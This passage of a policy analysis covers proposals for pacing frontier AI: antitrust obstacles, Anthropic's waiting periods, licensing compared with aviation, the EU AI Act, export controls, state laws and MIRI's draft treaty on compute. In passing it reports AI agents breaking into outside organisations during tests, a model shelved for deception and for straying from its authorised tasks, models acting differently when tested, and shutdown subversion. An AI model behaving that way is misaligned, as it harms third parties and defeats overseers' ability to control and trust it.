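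Companies can publish safety research, warn each other about attacks or hire the same evaluators with much less antitrust risk, because none of this limits what they sell. The risk is higher when they agree on shared dates, caps on training or a common waiting period, which are the measures that would slow development. *Coordinated Pausing* identified antitrust law as a serious obstacle in 2023, and Amodei accepts that some of the most useful coordination is "legally challenging".

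The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though its answer would not stop private lawsuits. Congress could exempt a narrow class of safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also write the speed limit into law, which would avoid most of the antitrust problem because companies that each obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

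Sacks's complaint that the companies wanted to "form a cartel" has support from people with very different politics. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks that could go ahead without waiting for new leadership in Washington. A broad exemption would be dangerous. Executives who meet to agree on how long to wait before using a new model could easily go on to agree on prices, or on standards that only large companies can afford to meet. A narrow exemption, with officials present and a published record, would be harder to abuse.

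The lack of an exemption does not excuse a company from acting on its own, as Altman conceded. OpenAI and Anthropic both later held back models even though they had no exemption.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the one-page document that Sacks had welcomed. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators. The White House and several competitors were therefore backing a version of the idea seventeen days after Amodei had committed Anthropic to it.

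The accord sets no deadlines and has no legal force. A signatory would break its promise but no law if it never admitted an evaluator or hid its important systems from one. The accord does not cover companies that did not sign. It does give journalists, employees and future legislators something to hold the six companies to, and it was a considerable concession from a president who had called the whole matter a hoax two weeks earlier. But it does not remove each company's stated fear of being the only one to slow down.

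### The November proposals

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turns from agreements between companies to legislation. It outlines an American law with five elements, which Lifland (2026) quotes and examines in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly.
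- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models under compulsory rules.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

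The government could therefore intervene before a model's release, and even before its training. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not secret or arbitrary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Amodei would thus keep product liability alongside a government approval process, which answers one of Sacks's objections, that approval would replace liability.

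The waiting period is the most original element. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, or longer if a qualified agency decides so, a company would have to do its AI research with older models instead of its new one. Each new model would start speeding up research later, and people would have some time to find its faults before it helped make the next one. The rule would not stop doctors or engineers from using the new model in the meantime. It also avoids having to draw a line between acceptable and dangerous uses of AI in AI research. Companies already use AI to write routine code and make their chips run more efficiently, and nobody proposes to forbid that. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt what he calls full recursive self-improvement, with no person involved or able to follow. A line between the two is difficult to draw because the work changes by degrees.

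Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effect using the group's model of AI progress. If the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months. It would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges. Lifland considers the method promising but wants longer waits, because the group believes the world needs many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough.

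The fifth element has a different weakness, because an official has to judge that safety has not kept up before blocking a model. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment can settle disputes over that judgment. The group would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which is easier to measure. It still supports the power to block, because it trusts the companies even less to weigh their own profits against a risk to the public.

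Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about a pause. In June the company thought it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and in September Amodei included a full pause among his levels of agreement. But in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Perhaps he meant that a pause is impossible under present conditions, which would fit with the earlier documents. Even so, the latest document gives less reason than the first to think Anthropic would ever support a pause.

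### What the companies have done

The November essay also describes steps Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law. The company has begun to work with embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into greater capabilities. Anthropic has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment. The delay does not cover the rest of its research. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company moved technical staff into safeguards work.

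Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems right for Anthropic's place in the race, but the delay matters far less for the world's safety. Lifland estimates that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. While the training run waits, researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in it. The shorter 14-day wait may achieve more if the company applies it to every model. On the same estimates, it would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks.

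METR's finding about Anthropic's speed leads to a similar conclusion. If the company stopped all work for six weeks in every half-year, which is much more than it has done, it would have 20 weeks left. At double its old speed, it would make as much progress in those 20 weeks as it once made in 40.

Outsiders have reason to wonder whether the delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. In the discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining a set of models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the announcement was so public that an employee would expose a fake. Neither could know, but an embedded evaluator could settle the question. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day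 of the announcement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026), though the price of a company listed 11 days earlier can jump for many reasons.

In September, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's alignment standards, according to Jain, who had signed the July petition. It had shown more deception and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. This is good evidence that a safety team can stop a product the company wants to sell, even with competitors close behind.

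The September endorsements did not slow the industry much. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and nine days later Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Some of these models may have been nearly complete when Amodei wrote in September, and a company can train models more carefully while still releasing them often.

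### Can the leader of a race slow it down?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and applies it to Anthropic. The company was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks somebody else should set the pace, because even a sincere person with that much to gain will find it easier to believe in one that keeps the company ahead.

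On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a harsher statement. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic dropped in February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) the same day.

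Amodei's defence is what he calls the race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it because they want the same employees and customers. He denies that the phrase means building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead makes everyone go faster.

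Mowshowitz thinks this admission gives too much away. He argues that by leading, Anthropic draws its competitors into both a race towards better practices and a race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Since Amodei also concedes that a company can influence others from second place, Mowshowitz sees little reason to accept the drawbacks of being first.

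There is some evidence for each of them. Less than three weeks after one company committed to embedded evaluators, they were part of a White House accord, a clear example of the race to the top. But letting evaluators in is a small sacrifice for a developer compared with slowing down. On speed, Anthropic loosened its boldest promise in February, and by November METR found that it was moving about twice as fast as the year before.

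## Binding law and licensing

When Anthropic loosened its promise to halt dangerous work in February 2026, nobody outside the company could hold it to the original. A company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it hurts its business, but it can't withdraw from a statute, because only a legislature can repeal one. A statute also applies to every competitor at once, so a developer that spends three months making a model safer does not lose its customers to one that skipped the work. Voters can also remove the legislators who wrote a bad law, a power they don't have over a chief executive.

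Even a developer can accept much of this case. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) protests against an order to withdraw two of the company's models, but supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded after the summer's break-ins that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants compulsory incident reports, the ability to investigate serious cases and a better view of how companies use their models internally.

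The argument favours statutes, but governments often act on AI by weaker means. An executive order is hardly more durable than a company's promise, because a single president can cancel it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

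### How licensing works

Under licensing, a developer needs a public authority's permission to train or release a model. The system's designers have to decide what triggers a review, who examines the model, what evidence counts, who may refuse permission and where the developer can appeal, questions that were settled long ago in aviation.

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States must first have the design approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issues a type certificate. Major changes to an existing design go through the same process. The FAA and the manufacturer first agree on which safety standards apply and how the manufacturer will show that the aircraft meets them. FAA engineers then examine evidence from calculations, ground tests and test flights, although the agency delegates much of the checking to approved employees of the manufacturer.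 The FAA can refuse the certificate, and the manufacturer can challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court. If a fault appears later, the agency can ground every aircraft of that type.

The FAA also gets involved well before anything is on sale, because even a prototype needs an experimental certificate before it can fly.

For AI, each of these steps is harder. Training compute would be a simple trigger, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of danger. A test of capabilities tracks the danger more closely, but the model has to be built before anyone can test it. Evidence is the biggest problem. Aviation standards require that a failure able to destroy an airliner happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from the reliability of the parts. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI model, so an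 examiner would have to rely on records of its training, attempts to break its safeguards and tests of its behaviour. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most far-reaching law on frontier models in force, but it lets developers release a model without a licence and holds them accountable afterwards. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and presumes that one poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

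These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw its model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can contest the fine in the EU's courts. For a company with €50 billion in sales, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A developer that expects to win a market worth trillions might accept such a fine, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the greater deterrent.

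The first test came quickly, in October, when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, announced that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and used its legal power to request more.

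The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case will depend on an exemption for research. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Several lawyers therefore doubt that the Commission can punish anyone for them. But the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that may stem from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a breach of that duty. The exemption would be harder to invoke if one of the models involved was already on sale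 in Europe. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Act would do little to regulate the stage of work in which the year's most alarming incidents happened.

### Voluntary review and export controls in the United States

The American government came closer to licensing than the EU did, though it denied doing so. Trump's executive order of 2 June invited developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities before release. It expressly gave companies no rights enforceable in court (White House). The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the arrangement would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Another article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would have immediately stopped a compulsory system with no basis in statute, so the president could hardly have gone further by himself.

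The Commerce Department used a different method, an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic received one at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one was far broader, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos or Fable, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationalities at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

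The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds several novelties in the letter. The department had previously controlled a model's weights, but never the model itself. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not yet have that power. One of the letter's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The firm nonetheless sees some factual basis for the government's concern, because the models can reportedly attack computers.

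Anthropic also disputed the technical case. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #173*, agreed that no company could fully remove the problem. To repair insecure code, a model must first find the weakness, and an attacker can use what it finds.

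On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This followed weeks of negotiation. Anthropic set out four commitments to work more closely with the government, including one on access to models before release, GovConWire reported. OpenAI, which limited GPT-5.6 without receiving such an order, said it did not think this process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

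Conner called the result a de facto licensing system in Lawfare in October. From the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly argued in June that the supposedly voluntary programme was really involuntary. The programme has counterparts to some of the steps that aviation regulators follow. A classified threshold triggers the review, and security agencies examine the model against classified tests. Nobody has formal power to refuse a model, but the Commerce Department has shown that it can have one withdrawn within hours. The order provides no appeal. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued over the June letter, but export-control law exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review, so a challenger generally has to prove that the department exceeded its powers or violated the constitution.

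Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. The action does answer one common doubt about regulation, because a government withdrew a frontier model worldwide in an evening. But it lacked a published standard and a neutral judge of the evidence. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) described the executive order as the basis of a workable regime, but faulted it for not making participation compulsory, which only Congress could do securely.

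### State laws

States passed their own laws while Congress was still debating. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with heavier duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they followed it when they release a model. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

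Neither law requires developers to get permission. Both rely on public disclosure, and a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it has broken no rule. California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow, mostly limited to cases where someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has come about. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, which helps explain why Toner could find no rule requiring OpenAI to disclose it.

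The legislators behind these laws do not think the laws are enough. On 3 September 2026, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes of New York, Scott Wiener of California and two sponsors of a similar law in Illinois issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It asked AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent parties to verify it. The legislators insisted that this would not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. They thought coordination between the companies was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

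### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would go much further. A licensing authority decides whether a particular model is safe enough, whereas this bill would ban one class of AI outright and halt work on other advanced systems until such an authority exists. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on the same day as the joint statement, before releasing its full text, and it has not become law.

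*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, sets out three main measures. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. That regulator, a cabinet-level department of AI, would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also make a worldwide ban an aim of American foreign policy.

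The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that human-level AI and reserve "superintelligence" for something far beyond it. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Sanders and Casar do not list these traits in their summary, but they give subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of capabilities that the department would require to be removed.

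Reason objects that the bill would make existing AI a crime, and the sponsors' own words lend the objection some support. Current models match people at programming, translation and much of mathematics, and OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised cyberattack in July. A prosecutor could argue that the ban covers several products on sale today. Because violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years, developers need to know in advance what is banned. Congress could fix this by setting a much higher threshold or by letting the new department specify tests. A harder problem is that nobody knows how to recognise superintelligence reliably before a company has built it.

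In November Casar described a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would regulate how AI is developed, so officials would not have to judge how intelligent a system is. But Congress would have to specify how much of the research AI may direct. Because the companies would hold the evidence, the ban could work only if inspectors had access to internal records.

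Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that support for the broader bill was unclear, but took its announcement as a sign that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, had already found common ground in opposing data centres.

### Secrecy, expertise and capture

A licensing authority has great power over the companies it examines, because they can't earn any revenue from a finished product until it approves. An administration could use that power to demand favours. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the first conditions might serve the public while later ones restrict speech. Anthropic is a worrying test case. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Just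 Security noted speculation that the June letter was part of the same campaign. Nobody has proved this, and the letter's secrecy also makes it difficult to disprove.

The administration has kept its testing framework secret despite a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document in August and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). At the end of October the government refused to release the key documents, even though it had reached an agreement with the group in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It withheld all 60 pages it had found. The framework itself takes up seven of them (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*).

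Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published list of hacking tests would help both attackers and companies that wanted to train their models to pass, but the government does not need to hide the whole process. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials keep the detailed tests classified and publish the threshold that triggers a review. Export controls on chips already use public thresholds for measures such as processor speed. With a public threshold, developers would know when to expect a review. To show that the decision was fair, the authority would also have to give written reasons, and a court would need the power to see the classified evidence.

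Expertise is a harder problem. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen considers defining a "covered frontier model" the hardest part of the order to carry out. The order also brought no new money. Regulators usually make up for missing expertise by relying on industry, which can be dangerous. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain a change to its flight-control software. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Independent evaluators would be better than a developer's own staff, and some already exist. Before Fable's launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic cooperated with that testing, but a regulator also has to deal with companies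 that do not.

The American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, objects that licensing can become a "competitive moat" around the largest companies. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, it prefers standards that practitioners develop from experience. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety staff, and a long review hurts a start-up with six months of money left far more than it hurts Google. Stan found that the secret American framework already favoured the big developers that had read it. California's revenue threshold is a reasonable answer to this objection because it keeps the heaviest duties away from small firms. But it can also exempt a small firm with a dangerous model, so a licensing law would need a second trigger based on capability.

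### Models in the laboratory and abroad

A licence for release does not cover models that companies are still using only internally, as Toner argued after the Hugging Face attack. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) adds that companies may never release some of their most capable models. He wants American officials to include those models when they decide what to review. A stricter release rule could make the problem worse, since a company that cannot sell a model may still use it to build the next one.

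Lawmakers could require companies to get permission earlier, before a large training run or before using a new model in their own research, much as a prototype aircraft needs a certificate before its first flight. Amodei's November proposals would also cover internal use. The drawback is a more intrusive regulator, with access to trade secrets and to work that may never become a product.

Developers in other countries are harder to reach. Europe uses its market as leverage, because a foreign company that wants European customers has to obey European rules. Some companies stay away instead. Mowshowitz mentions that Apple is keeping its new Siri assistant out of Europe because of a different EU law. Keeping a model out of Europe protects Europeans from its direct use but does not stop anyone from building it elsewhere. RANE warns that American restrictions on release could slow innovation at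 home and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

Open-weight models make this even harder. Khawam thinks export controls can reduce their risks only at certain chokepoints. American law may also protect their publication. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

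A US law can achieve a great deal while the leading developers are American, because it governs the companies that would otherwise cross a dangerous threshold first. It would lose that advantage if those companies lost their lead. Binding a Chinese company or a foreign state's own project would require an agreement between governments, such as a treaty limit on training compute.

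## An international agreement to halt superintelligence

Governments could use a treaty limit on training compute to slow AI development or to halt it. The most detailed draft aims to halt it by banning development beyond a specified level until specified conditions are met. Its supporters think that only slowing development would leave the main danger in place.

### Why stop rather than slow down

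Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would wipe out humanity, whoever built it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In their view, nobody knows how to give such a system goals that people could accept. Building it in 2032 instead of 2028 would only delay the disaster unless researchers had solved this problem by then, and a limit on the pace of development would not require companies to wait for a solution.

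Their colleague Aaron Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, getting closer every second without knowing where the edge is. Slowing down helps only if the driver will see the edge in time, and AI developers have a poor record of recognising danger in time. They cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, and OpenAI's staff did not understand the early signs of the July break-in.

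One can argue for a halt without being sure of disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. It compares this with the nuclear industry, which takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The 10% is an opinion, since there is no record of comparable events to calculate it from, but the comparison deserves serious attention even if the chance is only 1%.

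Supporters of pacing reply, with good reason, that stronger AI could help solve alignment. Amodei wants to keep building somewhat stronger models because researchers can study real misbehaviour in them, and AI companies hope AI will soon do much of the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. But they suspect early systems will be too weak to solve alignment quickly and stronger ones too dangerous to rely on, so they call the plan an irresponsible gamble. If they are wrong, a halt would deprive researchers of their best tool for solving alignment and so ending the halt. No experiment has yet settled the question.

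### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 campaigners released the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence organised by the Future of Life Institute that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, sets out two conditions for lifting the ban. Scientists would have to agree broadly that people can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public would have to support the project strongly.

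Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. In the discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a reader cited a poll in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, while 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

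The statement leaves open who would judge whether its conditions had been met. Scientists could disagree for years, and a government might treat a vote in its own parliament as public support. A ban would probably need foreign inspectors in data centres and limits on what scientists may publish, and someone can oppose building superintelligence now without agreeing to either.

### The draft agreement

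MIRI's draft, by Scher and three colleagues, followed in November 2025. Earlier proposals included *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which called for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. In August 2025, Scher described a version of MIRI's draft that relied on a new international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. The November draft leaves more of the checking to the United States and China, because neither is likely to trust checks made by anyone else. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an example and call its figures best guesses that negotiators would revise.

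Article I commits each member not to develop superintelligence or allow anyone on its territory to do so. Members must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the agreement limits training compute instead and treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids the vague definition that weakens the Sanders and Casar bill, but it also forbids many harmless models.

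Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. Other powerful states could join later. A technical body handles daily business, and its director can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state, so the draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

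Articles II, IV and V set the main limits. The unit for chips is the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a new model | Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No permission needed |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
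| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

A developer that wants to train a model in the middle band must submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also exempt work it considers safe, such as training for self-driving cars or medicine, even above the upper limit.

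The upper limit is below the amount of compute some developers had already used to train a model. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave a margin for better training methods. They compare the limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they had already built.

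Article V gives members 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips, and big data centres can stay where they are. Article VI covers chip factories. It lets inspectors follow each new chip to a monitored site and lets the Council cap yearly production. Article VII requires continuous checks on how the chips are used. If inspectors cannot tell how certain chips are being used, the operator must switch those chips off.

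### Three systems under the agreement

Suppose a university group trains a small language model with 5×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP on 16 H100s. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, this takes just under four days. The group needs no permission, and the chips can stay on campus because the monitoring rule applies only above 16 chips. A follow-up model ten times larger would take about five weeks and need approval from both governments. If the group added a third server of eight chips to its first two, it would have to move the whole cluster to a monitored site and use it remotely. The group could not test a new method that made general-purpose models much cheaper to train, even on a tiny model, because the research rules depend on the subject, not the size of the experiment.

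A frontier developer has far less freedom. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the level at which California's law begins to apply, is a hundred times over the upper limit, so its developer could not train another like it. If the model already existed when the agreement took effect, the company could keep it and train it further with up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the original amount. Anything above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need approval. The draft applies this cap to each run but doesn't specify how to count a long series of small ones, and negotiators would have to settle that.

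A company could keep running a commercial chatbot under the agreement. It would have to register the data centre, admit inspectors and perhaps accept slower connections between chips, which hamper large training runs much more than answering customers. The company could rewrite the chatbot's instructions and make modest updates, but the chatbot's knowledge would gradually become outdated, and the company could not replace it with a much more capable general model.

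The chatbot is also the case where the draft is most clearly out of date. When Scher and colleagues wrote it, they judged that people could not advance superintelligence much just by running existing models, but by June 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's internal code. They reason that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, a regime has to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Inspectors would then need to know what customers ask the chatbot to do, or governments would have to withdraw the most capable models from general use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive, but they do not specify them in detail.

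### Restricting research

A fixed limit on compute grows weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. After four years the limit would be about a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a home computer. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 put the decline at perhaps sixtyfold a year, which would bring the limit down to home computers within a year.

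To stop AI methods from improving, Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on spreading training across many small sites, on better AI chips and on better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members may not fund, teach or publish banned research, and Article IX requires them to punish people who carry it out. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted if it does not advance general abilities.

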